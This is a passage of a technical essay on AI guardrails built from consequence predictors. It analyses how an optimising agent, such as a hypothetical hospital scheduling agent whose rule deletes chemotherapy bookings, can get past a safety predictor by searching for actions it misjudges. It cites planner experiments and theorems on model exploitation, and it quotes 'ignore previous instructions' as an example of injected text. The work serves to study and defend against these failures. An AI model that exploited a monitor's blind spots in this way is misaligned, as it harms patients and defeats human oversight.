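Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative margins, which means setting the guardrail's threshold below the risk people would accept. Suppose a margin cut the hospital predictor's miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to one in a million. With 100,000 versions per change, the agent's chance of completing its plan would fall from more than 99.9% to about 4 × 10^-21. The agent would need ten million versions per change to restore its original chance. A margin can therefore give excellent protection against an agent with a known limit on its attempts, though it also causes more false alarms.

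They also recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large. In the interview, Bengio describes a predictor that estimates how reliable each answer is and rejects questions it cannot answer reliably. The 2026 paper suggests, as future work, explicitly estimating the predictor's error so that the threshold can adapt around critical decisions. The agent would then need an action for which the predictor underestimates the harm and the second estimate understates the predictor's error. Such actions should be rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the two estimates fail together, which seems likely if both come from the same data.

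Another safeguard is to let people audit the predictor's reasoning. In the proposed design, the Explainer suggests natural-language statements that bear on a question, and the predictor assigns them probabilities and combines these into its answer. For the rule that deleted chemotherapy bookings, the explanation might include the statement "duplicate bookings are clerical errors", and a nurse from the cancer clinic could spot the mistake. This could catch honest errors as well as hidden goals, but only if someone reads the explanations of the actions that pass. Training also penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another. This makes deception harder, but a false belief about duplicate bookings can still be consistent. Explanations also won't reveal knowledge that the model cannot put into words.

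The paper's structural defences deal mainly with deceptive text. Training data and imported documents reach the predictor as records of who said what, so it treats an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" as evidence that someone wrote those words rather than as a command. When the training data contains a planted false claim, the predictor weighs the possibility that the claim is true against other explanations of why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial robustness and leave further work to the future. They acknowledge that an attacker might still corrupt the training data systematically or interfere with the system that labels the sources. The defence also does little against the hospital's agent, which can describe its changes truthfully and still benefit when the predictor misjudges their effects.

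People can also add safeguards outside the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one component of a wider system with independent verification and operational controls. In the hospital, a separate check could count the patients who had lost their follow-up appointments and stop the plan after the first clinic, even if the predictor had approved every change.

Bengio's longer-term answer is to train the agent and the guardrail together, as parts of one neural network. The developers could then keep the agent from optimising heavily where the guardrail is uncertain. This would address the source of the selection, although the agent could still exploit errors the guardrail was confident about. It also requires control over the agent's training. In the short term, Bengio proposes adding the predictor to existing agents that other companies have trained and that nobody fully trusts.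 The guardrail's developers would not control the training of those agents.

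## What accuracy guarantees once an agent optimises against the predictor

Developers usually report a predictor's accuracy as an average over test cases. The hospital, for example, might test its predictor on 10,000 scheduling changes that staff have made. The agent will make different changes, and the guardrail's safety depends on the predictor's error for the actions the agent chooses.

### Average error and the error an optimiser reaches

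Suppose the predictor gives exactly the right harm probability for 9,999 of 10,000 past changes. The remaining change was certain to cause harm, but the predictor gave that harm a probability of 0. The average squared error is 0.0001, and its square root, e, is 0.01. But if an agent always makes the misjudged change, the predictor's error is 1 every time.

How misleading the average is depends on how far the agent's choices differ from the test cases. For each action, divide the agent's probability of choosing it by its frequency in the test data, and let C be the average of this ratio over the agent's choices. Then

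agent's average error ≤ e × √C.

If the agent chooses each action as often as that action appears in the data, C is 1. For the agent that always makes the misjudged change, C is 10,000 and the limit is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which equals the predictor's actual error on that change.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what average accuracy guarantees in best-of-N sampling, where a language model drafts N answers and a reward model picks one. The reward model's average error, e, is measured on the language model's own drafts, so the test data match the candidates. Even so, the paper proves that the chosen answer can be worse than a good one by an amount that grows like e × √N, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

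An example shows where the square root comes from. If e is still 0.01, the reward model could overrate one draft in 100 by 0.1 and be right about the rest. With 100 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated. With the same e, the reward model could instead overrate one draft in 10,000 by 1, the full width of a scale from 0 to 1, and there is the same 63% chance that 10,000 drafts include at least one of these. Generating 100 times as many drafts can therefore turn up an error ten times as large, even though the measured accuracy is the same.

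This is a worst case, and a particular reward model may do much better. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate (how often its answer beats a competitor's), although it remains open to reward hacking. But for any selection method, Huang and colleagues construct cases in which it falls short of some good policy by at least a quarter of e × √C, where C now measures how rare that policy's answers are among the drafts.

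Developers could instead try to limit the largest error. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a guarantee that weakens as the reward model's largest error grows. A limit on the largest error holds wherever the agent searches, but it is much harder to establish than an average error.

### From scores to predicted consequences

A harm probability is a score for an action, so the argument about reward models applies directly if the agent selects actions by that score. A predictor that simulates what staff and patients do day after day has an additional problem, because it starts each day's prediction from the previous predicted day, and errors can carry forward.

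Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case. Their learner records what happened after various actions, fits a world model to the records and computes the policy with the lowest predicted cost. Later costs count less, with each step weighted by a discount factor γ relative to the step before. If the learner finds the best policy in its model, then for any rival policy

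true cost of chosen policy − true cost of rival ≤ ½ × (c_chosen + c_rival) × K × e₁.

Here e₁ is the model's average one-step prediction error on the training data. K converts one-step errors into total cost, and equals γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of costs in one step. For each policy, c is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in a situation to how often that combination appears in the data.

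Suppose γ = 0.9, e₁ = 0.001 and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then K is 90 and no policy can cost more than 10 in total. If both policies behave exactly as in the data, the chosen one is at most 0.09 worse than its rival. If the chosen policy instead takes some action 100 times as often as it appears in the data, the limit rises to about 4.5. Ross and Bagnell prove that their bound is tight, meaning that in some cases the loss is this large.

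They consider c_rival unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a policy that spends its time where there are hardly any data. The greater difficulty is c_chosen, because it depends on which policy the learner picks. Where data are scarce, the model may badly underestimate costs, and the learner will then favour policies that go there. For example, a helicopter controller trained on flights near an expert's path can end up flying where its model is wrong. If the data come from one existing policy, the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the old one.

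Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to run the new policy, add the results to the data, refit the model and repeat. Their guarantee for this method no longer depends on c_chosen. But without a reliable simulator, a hospital would have to carry out doubtful proposals to find out whether they hurt anyone. The remedy also conflicts with the fixed training dataset in Bengio and colleagues' design.

Good calibration does not solve the problem either. A predictor is well calibrated if events it gives a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that calibration on average does not prove that predictions are calibrated for the plans selected for execution. It also notes that a model can predict the average next observation well and still rank candidate actions incorrectly.

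### Ranking two policies the wrong way round

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns wrong ordering into a definition of model exploitation. Let J_real(π) be the total discounted reward that policy π would earn in reality, and J_model(π) the total that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if the agent has two policies, π and π′, for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

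In the hospital, π might confirm doubtful bookings by phone and π′ might delete them. If confirming works better in reality but the model predicts a better result from deleting, an agent that switches from π to π′ improves its predicted result and worsens the real one.

The main theorem concerns policy sets that contain an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy that has close enough action probabilities. An agent has such a set if it overbooks each clinic with some probability and can adjust each probability separately. For these sets, the model is exploitable in every case that is neither trivial (all policies have the same value) nor equivalent (the model and reality rank all policies identically).

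The theorem rules out a coarse but safe model on any policy set with an open subset. Such a model would sometimes rate two policies as equal when one is better, but would never rate the worse one higher.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Their proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the reward function. World models needed a different proof because a policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities (the probabilities of each next situation).

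### The argument from gradients

The gradient of J at any policy is the direction in which changing the action probabilities raises J fastest. The proof compares the gradients of J_real and J_model.

If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise J_model and lower J_real. A small step in that direction and an equal step in the opposite direction produce the two policies the definition requires.

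In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. Then J_model and J_real must rank all policies identically, even outside the subset, because each is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and the values of such a function in one small region determine it everywhere. So if J_model and J_real rank even one pair of policies differently, and neither is constant, every open subset of policies contains a reversed pair.

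Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the theorem, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one contains an open region. The theorem also applies to nearly deterministic policies, which choose one action in each situation with at least some fixed probability below 1.

Restricting the agent to near-optimal policies can still limit the damage. If every policy the agent may use performs within one unit of the best in reality, mistaking a worse one for a better one loses at most one unit. But an agent that plans with the model can identify only the policies that the model predicts will perform well, and those can perform much worse in reality.

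### Policy sets the theorem does not cover

An agent that chooses from a thousand fixed scheduling rules has a finite policy set, which contains no open subset. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that finite policy sets always allow an imperfect but safe proxy. One can construct such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward function towards one that would reverse the order of some policies, and stopping as soon as two policies tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their theorem to exclude a degenerate case.

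World models have no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample has two situations and three policies. One policy earns a reward in both situations, another in only one, and the third in neither. Their order is the same whatever the transition probabilities are, so every model is equivalent to reality, and no model can be safe without being equivalent. But the example does not show that finite sets are dangerous, because no model can rank these policies wrongly. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets allow models that are safe without being equivalent to reality.

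A model ranks a finite set of policies correctly if its error in predicting each policy's value is less than half the smallest true difference in value between any two of them. This condition gets harder to meet as the number of policies grows, because the differences between them tend to shrink.

Even large errors need not change how a model ranks policies if the policies share them, because shared errors cancel in the comparison. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, derive an exact formula for this cancellation and test 45 policies for each of two simulated robots. Their rank correlations imply that the model ordered about 98% of pairs correctly in a running task and 90% in a walking task. But as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32, the policy the model ranked first fell further short of the best one in the walking task, as expected from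 the optimizer's curse, while the shortfall shrank in the running task.

The gradient argument only partly applies to agents built from neural networks. A network usually has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are situations it might face, so it cannot vary all its action probabilities independently, and the set of policies it can represent contains no open subset. The first part of the argument still works, because any parameter change that raises J_model and lowers J_real leads to a reversed pair. The second part can fail. In one of the paper's examples, the policies differ only in a single parameter, and a model whose transition probabilities are off by up to 0.14 ranks them all correctly.

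### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a tolerance, ε. The model is ε-exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies and the gap between them exceeds ε both in reality and in the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a tolerance of 1 equals the maximum reward for one step.

The guarantee depends on the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the total weight of all steps and serves as a measure of how far ahead the agent plans. With γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps. It also depends on the model's worst one-step error, δ. For a given situation and action, the error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next situations. δ is the maximum of this error over all situations and actions. The model is not ε-exploitable on any policy set if the effective horizon is at most

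H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The formula comes from a result in Lobel and Parr (2024), *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They follow how much the predicted and real distributions over situations overlap. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)^t remains after t steps, much as in Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation for the ninety-day plan. Adding up the possible loss of reward over all steps shows that, with effective horizon h, the model's error in the value of any policy is at most

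B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

Both gaps can exceed ε only if the model's errors for the two policies add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible if B ≤ ε, and solving B = ε for h gives H.

For ε = 1 the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long.

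| Worst one-step error δ | H for ε = 0.1 | H for ε = 1 | H for ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 322 |
| 0.000001 | 317 | 1,001 | 3,168 |

For an effective horizon of ninety days with ε = 1, the hospital's world model would need a worst-case daily error of at most about one in 8,000.

A small daily error can cause a larger loss as the horizon grows. In a simple example, a booking system earns one unit of reward per day until it fails, and it never recovers. The agent can use one of two update routines. The first never causes a failure, and the second causes one with a probability of 1% each day. The model swaps these two probabilities, so its worst daily error is 0.01, and an agent that trusts it picks the second routine. At an effective horizon of 11 days, the first routine earns 11 units and the second 10, a gap of exactly 1. The gap is wider at every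 longer horizon, so no horizon above 11 days is safe in general if the loss must stay within 1 unit. At 101 days, the first routine earns 101 units and the second 50.5, so the agent loses half of the achievable reward.

Even within the safe horizon, the agent can lose more than ε by following the model. The definition requires both gaps to exceed ε, so it excludes cases where the model rates two policies as almost equal but one is actually much better. The real loss is at most 2B, and so at most 2ε, because the model can underrate the better policy by at most B and overrate the worse one by at most B.

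### Large, harmful and findable reversals

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but the reversal may be tiny. The paper calculates the largest ε for which two of its three-state examples are ε-exploitable, with an effective horizon of 10. This ε is 0.66 in the example where δ is 0.81, and 4.35 in the one where δ is 0.64. The less accurate model, as measured by δ, is therefore much less exploitable. The limits calculated from δ are 8.79 and 8.52 respectively, which hardly distinguish the two.

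A reversal can also be harmless. If a guardrail blocks actions with an estimated harm probability above 1%, it doesn't matter whether the predictor swaps probabilities of 0.01% and 0.02%. But if the predictor reports a tenth of every real harm probability, it ranks all actions correctly and the guardrail still allows one with an 8% probability of harm, because the estimate is 0.8%. For a guardrail, the size of the errors near the threshold therefore matters more than the order of the estimates.

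The theorem does not show that an agent would find a reversed pair, either. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They point out that a complex policy with a poor predicted result and an excellent real one creates a reversal, but an agent that optimises the prediction is unlikely to come across it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* likewise makes no claim about how an agent searches. Experiments with planners in learned world models address how often agents find harmful reversals. The theorem also assumes a finite number of fully observable situations, an assumption that a hospital does not meet.

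The safe horizon avoids these objections because it limits the size of every reversal, including those an agent can't find. But developers would have to know δ, the predictor's maximum error over all situations and actions, and sampling cannot establish that maximum. Suppose the predictor is completely wrong in a blind spot that covers one in a million situation-action pairs. A test of 100,000 random pairs has a 90% chance of missing it. The developers might then conclude that δ is 0.0001 and plan 101 steps ahead with ε = 1. The real δ is 1, which gives a safe horizon of 2 steps.

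Even a single combination of situation and action is hard to check. As Ross and Bagnell note, each observed transition shows one outcome, not the probabilities of all possible outcomes. If an outcome happens half the time, the hospital would have to repeat the same action in the same situation about 25 million times to estimate its probability with a standard error of 0.0001.

Ariq and Ahmad found it difficult even to certify which of a few given policies is best, which should be much easier. With 64 real test runs per decision, their method could certify 13.2% of its choices in the running task and none in the walking task. They attribute this partly to their confidence intervals, which were wider than necessary.

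Developers can establish δ through testing only if they can try every action in every relevant situation many times. That may be possible for an infusion pump with ten settings, but not for an agent that writes its own changes to a hospital's software.

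## Experiments with planners that search inside learned world models

The exploitability theorem proves that almost any imperfect world model ranks some policies in the wrong order, but it doesn't prove that a search would find them. Experiments with planners can show how often a search does find them. A planner is an algorithm that searches for a sequence of actions and judges each candidate by the outcome a world model predicts. The world model therefore serves as the consequence predictor, and researchers can check its prediction by executing the chosen plan in a simulator.

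In an early example, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game, and the agent learned to exploit the model's errors. Boney and colleagues (2019) showed a case in which a plan's real return fell as the search went on, while its predicted return stayed high. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) cites that case and measures how often the same thing happens with recent world models.

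### When a longer search makes the plan worse

Tian and colleagues tested three publicly available world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. Each converts a camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the image, and predicts the next latent state after a block of five actions. The planner receives a starting image and a goal image, then searches for five blocks of actions whose predicted end state is as close as possible to the goal. The distance between the two is the plan's predicted cost.

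Most of the tests used a planner called the cross-entropy method, or CEM:

1. CEM draws 300 random action sequences.
2. The world model predicts the cost of each one.
3. CEM keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to them.
4. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of that distribution as its plan.

A second planner, MPPI, also works in rounds, but averages the candidates with weights that depend on their predicted cost.

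Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in the simulator after every round. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it does not. To measure how often a search ends in such a plan, they calculate the planner's adversarial rate, which is the fraction of problems solved in at least one round that the final plan fails to solve.

The effect was especially large on Wall, where the agent must go through a door into another room. With DINO-WM and CEM, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds but 39% after 30, even though the predicted cost kept falling. Doubling the search to 60 rounds lowered success to 28%. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. With LeWM, CEM's adversarial rate was 16% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and 7% on TwoRoom, another task with a door.

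| Task and world model | Adversarial rate with CEM | Adversarial rate with MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher (two-joint arm), LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | not tested |
| Cube, LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block), LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | not tested |
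| PushT, JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | not tested |
| PushT, DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | not tested |
| PointMaze (a ball in a maze), DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | not tested |

The adversarial rate overstates the decline because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 30 rounds solved it. On Cube, success fell only from 68% in the best round to 64% in the last, and some plans that barely succeed in one round probably fail in the next by chance. On Wall, the loss is large by either measure. In every case on Wall and Cube where a failing plan could be compared with one that worked, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan.

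In six of the thirteen combinations, the planner lost at most 8% of the problems it had solved, so an imperfect model does not always mislead a search. But no failures in 50 problems is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, which would be far too high for a guardrail.

### Why the failures were hard to detect

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position. Its error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake. The search then tended to select plans with actions that were too large.

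Fine-tuning on corrected positions cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised success from 39% to 82%. The 52% rate therefore reflects one faulty dataset and isn't typical of world models. It does show that ordinary testing can miss an error that a planner later finds by searching for low predicted costs. The faulty labels do not explain the failures on Cube or Reacher.

Keeping every action within the range of the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall to 37%. On Cube the rate stayed at 16%, because only 3% of the actions had been outside that range. The adversarial plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The limit also made CEM slightly less successful on Cube and TwoRoom.

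Another precaution is to look for signs that a prediction is unreliable. Tian and colleagues measured how often various scores would rate a plan that had stopped working as more suspicious than a randomly chosen plan that still worked. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predicted cost was right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example was right 47% and 46% of the time, and the best of several other novelty scores 56% and 63%.

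These scores fail because they are computed from the prediction, and the planner has already selected plans whose predicted outcome looks like a normal arrival at the goal. On Cube, 95% of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image is. A predictor that abstains only when the predicted outcome looks unfamiliar would therefore have given an estimate for nearly all of these plans.

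The team also executed 50 candidates from single rounds to check how much of the difference in their predicted costs was real. On Wall, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their true costs in round 10, but only 44% did in round 20. This percentage plays the same role as h² in Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse, which determines how far to move an estimate back towards the average. A correction fitted to round 10 would therefore have been much too weak in round 20. To correct a predictor's estimates, developers would need to measure its errors on candidates that have been through as much selection as the ones the agent will propose.

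### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, uses a second network that works backwards. Given two consecutive states, it estimates which actions lead from one to the other. The researchers train it on real recordings, apply it to the states the world model predicts for a plan, and compare the result with the actions the plan contains. The planner then minimises

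predicted cost + weight × average squared mismatch.

Suppose a plan's actions add up to ten units of movement east, but its predicted states look like the result of five. The mismatch for that block is (10 − 5)² = 25, and the planner will tend to prefer a plan whose actions and predicted states agree.

The network estimates only the sum of the five actions in a block, because the states before and after the block do not determine the separate actions. Five moves of one unit each can lead to the same state as a single move of five units. On TwoRoom, a network trained to recover the sum explained 96% of the sum's variation in held-out data, while one trained to recover the separate actions did no better than predicting their average.

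The check helps whenever the adversarial plan's extra mismatch, multiplied by the weight, exceeds its advantage in predicted cost, so it doesn't have to identify failing plans one by one. With the check, CEM's success rate rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, while planning time increased by at most 3.1%. MPPI's success rate with JEPA-WM on Wall rose from 56% to 94%. The check brought no significant gain for planners that already had a low adversarial rate, and on PushT with JEPA-WM the success rate dropped from 67% to 52%.

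A longer search may weaken the check as well. On Wall, CEM's success rate with the check fell from 76% to 65% when it ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, though on Cube it rose slightly. With the check, the planner minimises a score that depends on two networks, so it can find plans for which both are wrong.

In the hospital, a similar check could use a second model to infer which software change would produce the predicted bookings. This would catch a prediction that does not fit the proposed rule. It would probably miss the rule that deletes chemotherapy bookings, because the predictor mistakenly treats the duplicates as clerical errors, and both the rule and the prediction are consistent with that mistake.

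### Retraining the model on the planner's proposals

A more direct repair is to execute the planner's proposals and train the world model on what happened. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried this with DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. Their planner starts from one random action sequence and uses the model's gradients to calculate how a small change to each action would alter the predicted distance to the goal. It then adjusts all the actions to reduce that distance, and repeats. The planner takes about a tenth of the time CEM needs, but usually finds worse plans with the original model.

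Parthasarathy and colleagues offer two explanations. First, developers train a world model to predict the next state in recorded trajectories, but the planner chooses actions only to minimize the predicted distance to the goal. Those actions need not resemble the recorded ones, so they can lead to unfamiliar states where the model's errors build up. Second, the predicted distance may change so unevenly from one action sequence to another that the search gets stuck in a poor solution.

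Their first method, online world modelling, addresses the unfamiliar states. It is essentially Ross and Bagnell's remedy applied to a model that works from images. The planner searches for actions that lead from the start of a recorded trajectory to its goal, and a simulator supplies the states those actions actually produce, for retraining the model.

The second method, adversarial world modelling, needs no simulator. For each recorded step, the training algorithm shifts the state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state from these shifted inputs. This makes the predicted cost change more smoothly as the actions change, so it is easier to find a good plan by following gradients.

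The table shows how often the gradient planner reached the goal with its better optimiser. In the first three rows it executed a single plan, and in the others it replanned along the way.

| World model | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, single plan | 54% | 24% | 10% |
| Online retraining, single plan | 52% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial retraining, single plan | 82% | 70% | 34% |
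| Original, replanning | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Online retraining, replanning | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Adversarial retraining, replanning | 92% | 94% | 94% |

Adversarial retraining helped in every column, and with replanning it brought the gradient planner level with CEM or above it. Online retraining clearly helped only on PointMaze with replanning. On PushT, the original model predicted the planner's trajectories less accurately than the recorded ones. After online retraining it no longer did, but surprisingly the success rate with replanning stayed at 76%. The planner may have found new errors in the retrained model, or the predicted cost may have remained too uneven to search. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Each success rate comes from only about 50 trials, so differences of ten points could be due to chance.

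The method that worked better shifts the action but keeps the same target, so the model learns to treat similar actions alike. This is a drawback for a guardrail that screens software changes, because its predictor has to distinguish similar actions whose consequences differ. For example, a rule that merges bookings made for the same day might be harmless, while one that merges bookings within the same week could cancel chemotherapy sessions.

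### Repairing a model without executing its plans

In *RENEW* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy replace execution with human judgement. A person sees two short trajectories generated by the world model and picks the more realistic one. The person must judge realism because someone asked which trajectory does the task better might choose one that reaches a maze's exit by going through a wall.

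Let ℓ(A) be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each step of trajectory A. Training adjusts the model to fit the formula

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))).

If people keep rejecting trajectories that pass through walls, the model learns to give such steps a lower probability.

Each comparison conveys little information. A model trained from scratch on comparisons needed about a million of them to match the accuracy of one trained on roughly 1,000 observed steps. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and collects comparisons for situations where several copies of it make different predictions. With 1,600 comparisons, the fraction of steps the model predicted correctly in a 10 × 10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the situations were chosen at random.

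Bhamidipaty and colleagues replaced human judges with a program that had access to the true dynamics, so people would probably do worse. They also measured only prediction accuracy and did not let a planner search the repaired model. If a remaining error in the model opens a path through a wall, a planner might still find it.

This method would appeal to a hospital because nobody has to carry out a harmful plan to correct the model. But while most people can recognise a walk through a wall as a mistake, only someone who knows the cancer clinic would see that a predicted set of bookings is wrong. Focusing on predictions where the copies of the model disagree also draws attention away from confident mistakes that they all share.

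### Small gaps and other causes

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found little sign of exploitation. Their planner takes five action sequences from a learned policy, improves each with one gradient step, executes the first action of the best one and then plans again. They compared predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and found only small differences across three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the prediction horizon was short enough, and that replanning may have compensated for the model's errors.

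The result comes from a single task and a light search. The planner evaluated the model 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 for two older planners in the same experiments. The agent also kept adding its real experience to the training data, so the model could improve wherever the agent went. Tian and colleagues left DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM unchanged during planning, so those models could not improve in this way.

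In other tests of Dream-MPC, longer horizons or more optimisation steps sometimes made performance worse. Spieler and Behnke think an inaccurate model may be the reason. Their results are compatible with those on Wall, where CEM's plans improved for the first 11 rounds and then got worse.

Tian and colleagues also found that replanning helps. On Wall, with each search stopped after ten rounds, CEM solved 54% of the problems with its first plan and 88% after replanning once. Replanning works here because an agent that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can try again. A hospital's agent that causes a patient to miss chemotherapy can replan its next change, but it can't undo the delay.

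Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, question whether model errors cause all the failures that researchers have blamed on them. They studied methods that learn from a fixed dataset by training a policy on short simulated runs inside a world model. These methods often perform badly unless developers penalise actions whose predicted outcomes are uncertain, which researchers had taken as evidence that the policy exploits the model's errors.

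Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and kept everything else the same. On the three datasets for a walking robot, scores fell from between 88 and 115 to about 8, although they should have risen with no model errors left to exploit. Removing the uncertainty had also removed the penalties, and another problem then lowered the scores. On two of three datasets for a running robot, scores hardly changed.

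The other problem comes from stopping the simulated runs early. These methods learn a value for each action in each situation, meaning the total future reward they expect, using the update

value now ← immediate reward + γ × value of the next situation and action.

If every run stops after ten steps, the agent can reach some situations only on the tenth. It uses the values of these situations to update the values of earlier ones, but it never acts from them, so no experience corrects their values. The policy then steers towards the situations whose values are most overestimated. In a simple test environment, Sims and colleagues restored good performance by correcting the values of 0.4% of the situations the agent visited.

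This finding weakens the older evidence for model exploitation, but it cannot explain the failures on Wall or Cube, where the planners used no learned values and direct comparison with the simulator showed that the world model's predictions were wrong. Sims and colleagues treat model error as a separate problem and note that the learned models for their main benchmarks are very accurate.

It identifies another place where an agent could exploit a guardrail. Suppose the hospital's predictor simulates ninety days correctly and then uses a learned estimate of later harm. The agent could end up choosing rules that leave the hospital, on day ninety, in a situation where the estimate understates that harm.

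### From planners to guarded agents

The cross-entropy method (CEM) had no information about its tasks beyond the world model's predictions, and it had no goal that conflicted with the researchers'. It still chose plans that the model misjudged. The experiments therefore confirm that selection alone can exploit the errors of a model that reports its best predictions, even if the agent uses no deception and has no extra information.

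The numbers from these experiments do not apply directly to a guarded agent, because a planner minimises the predicted cost, while a guarded agent only has to keep it below a threshold. Suppose an agent has a million harmful actions to choose from, and each passes only if the predictor underestimates its harm by at least three standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, about 1,350 of them pass, with an average error of 3.3 standard deviations. A planner that minimised predicted harm would pick the action with the largest error, about 4.9 standard deviations. The guarded agent can pick whichever of the 1,350 actions serves its objective best, regardless of the size of the error.

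More search therefore leads a planner to larger and larger errors, which is why success on Wall rose and then fell. It gives a guarded agent more harmful actions that pass the guard, though their typical error stays the same. In the planning tasks, the planner also gained nothing from failure, and plans that worked had fairly low predicted costs, so it could still choose them over plans that failed. A guarded agent may gain more from some harmful actions than from any harmless one.

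Retraining is harder to transfer to a setting like a hospital. Parthasarathy and colleagues' online method retrained the PushT model by executing 6,000 of the planner's proposals in a simulator, including the ones that failed. A hospital could not safely do this with real patients. Any simulator it built would be another model with errors, and retraining on the simulator's outcomes would pass those errors on to the predictor.

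Even measuring the problem takes many executed plans. Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first test of whether a planner needs repair, which is reasonable for rates like 16% or 52%. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 approved actions is harmful, developers would need about 30,000 executions with no harmful outcomes. The agent they test would also have to search as hard as the one they intend to deploy, because a weaker search could miss failures that appear in deployment.

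## Arguments over whether a weaker predictor can foresee a stronger agent's plans

The planners in these experiments had no information beyond what the world model gave them. An agent that rewrites a hospital's software may know things its predictor doesn't, work out each proposal in more detail, and try far more proposals than anyone could examine closely. A predictor can be ahead of the agent in one respect and far behind in another, although people tend to sum up all these advantages by calling the agent smarter. Whether a weaker predictor can foresee the agent's plans therefore depends on what it is weaker at.

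### Knowledge, computation and attempts

The capability gap between agent and predictor has three parts. The knowledge gap is the difference in what they know about the world. The computation gap is the difference in how much computation each spends predicting the consequences of one action. The attempts gap arises because the agent can try many candidate actions and needs only one that the predictor misjudges.

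In a hypothetical version of the hospital, the two compare as follows.

| | Agent | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Records of how patients behave | 1 hospital | 200 hospitals |
| Knowledge of the scheduling software | has the full code | has the manual |
| Computing time per proposal | 1 second | 1 hour |
| Number of proposals | drafts 100,000 | judges whatever the agent submits |

The predictor has much more information about patients and computes 3,600 times as long per proposal. But according to the code, though not the manual, the pharmacy system cancels a patient's standing drug orders once the patient has no future bookings. A rule that deletes old placeholder bookings would therefore stop some patients' medication. The predictor could simulate ninety days of appointments in great detail and still rate the rule as safe, because its simulation leaves out the pharmacy. Computing for ten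 hours instead of one would not change that rating.

Making many attempts can also reduce the predictor's advantage in computation. The agent drafts its 100,000 proposals in about 28 hours. If it submits them all, the predictor needs 100,000 hours at an hour each, or more than eleven years on the same machine. If the managers allow only 100 hours, the predictor has 3.6 seconds per proposal and loses most of its lead in computation.

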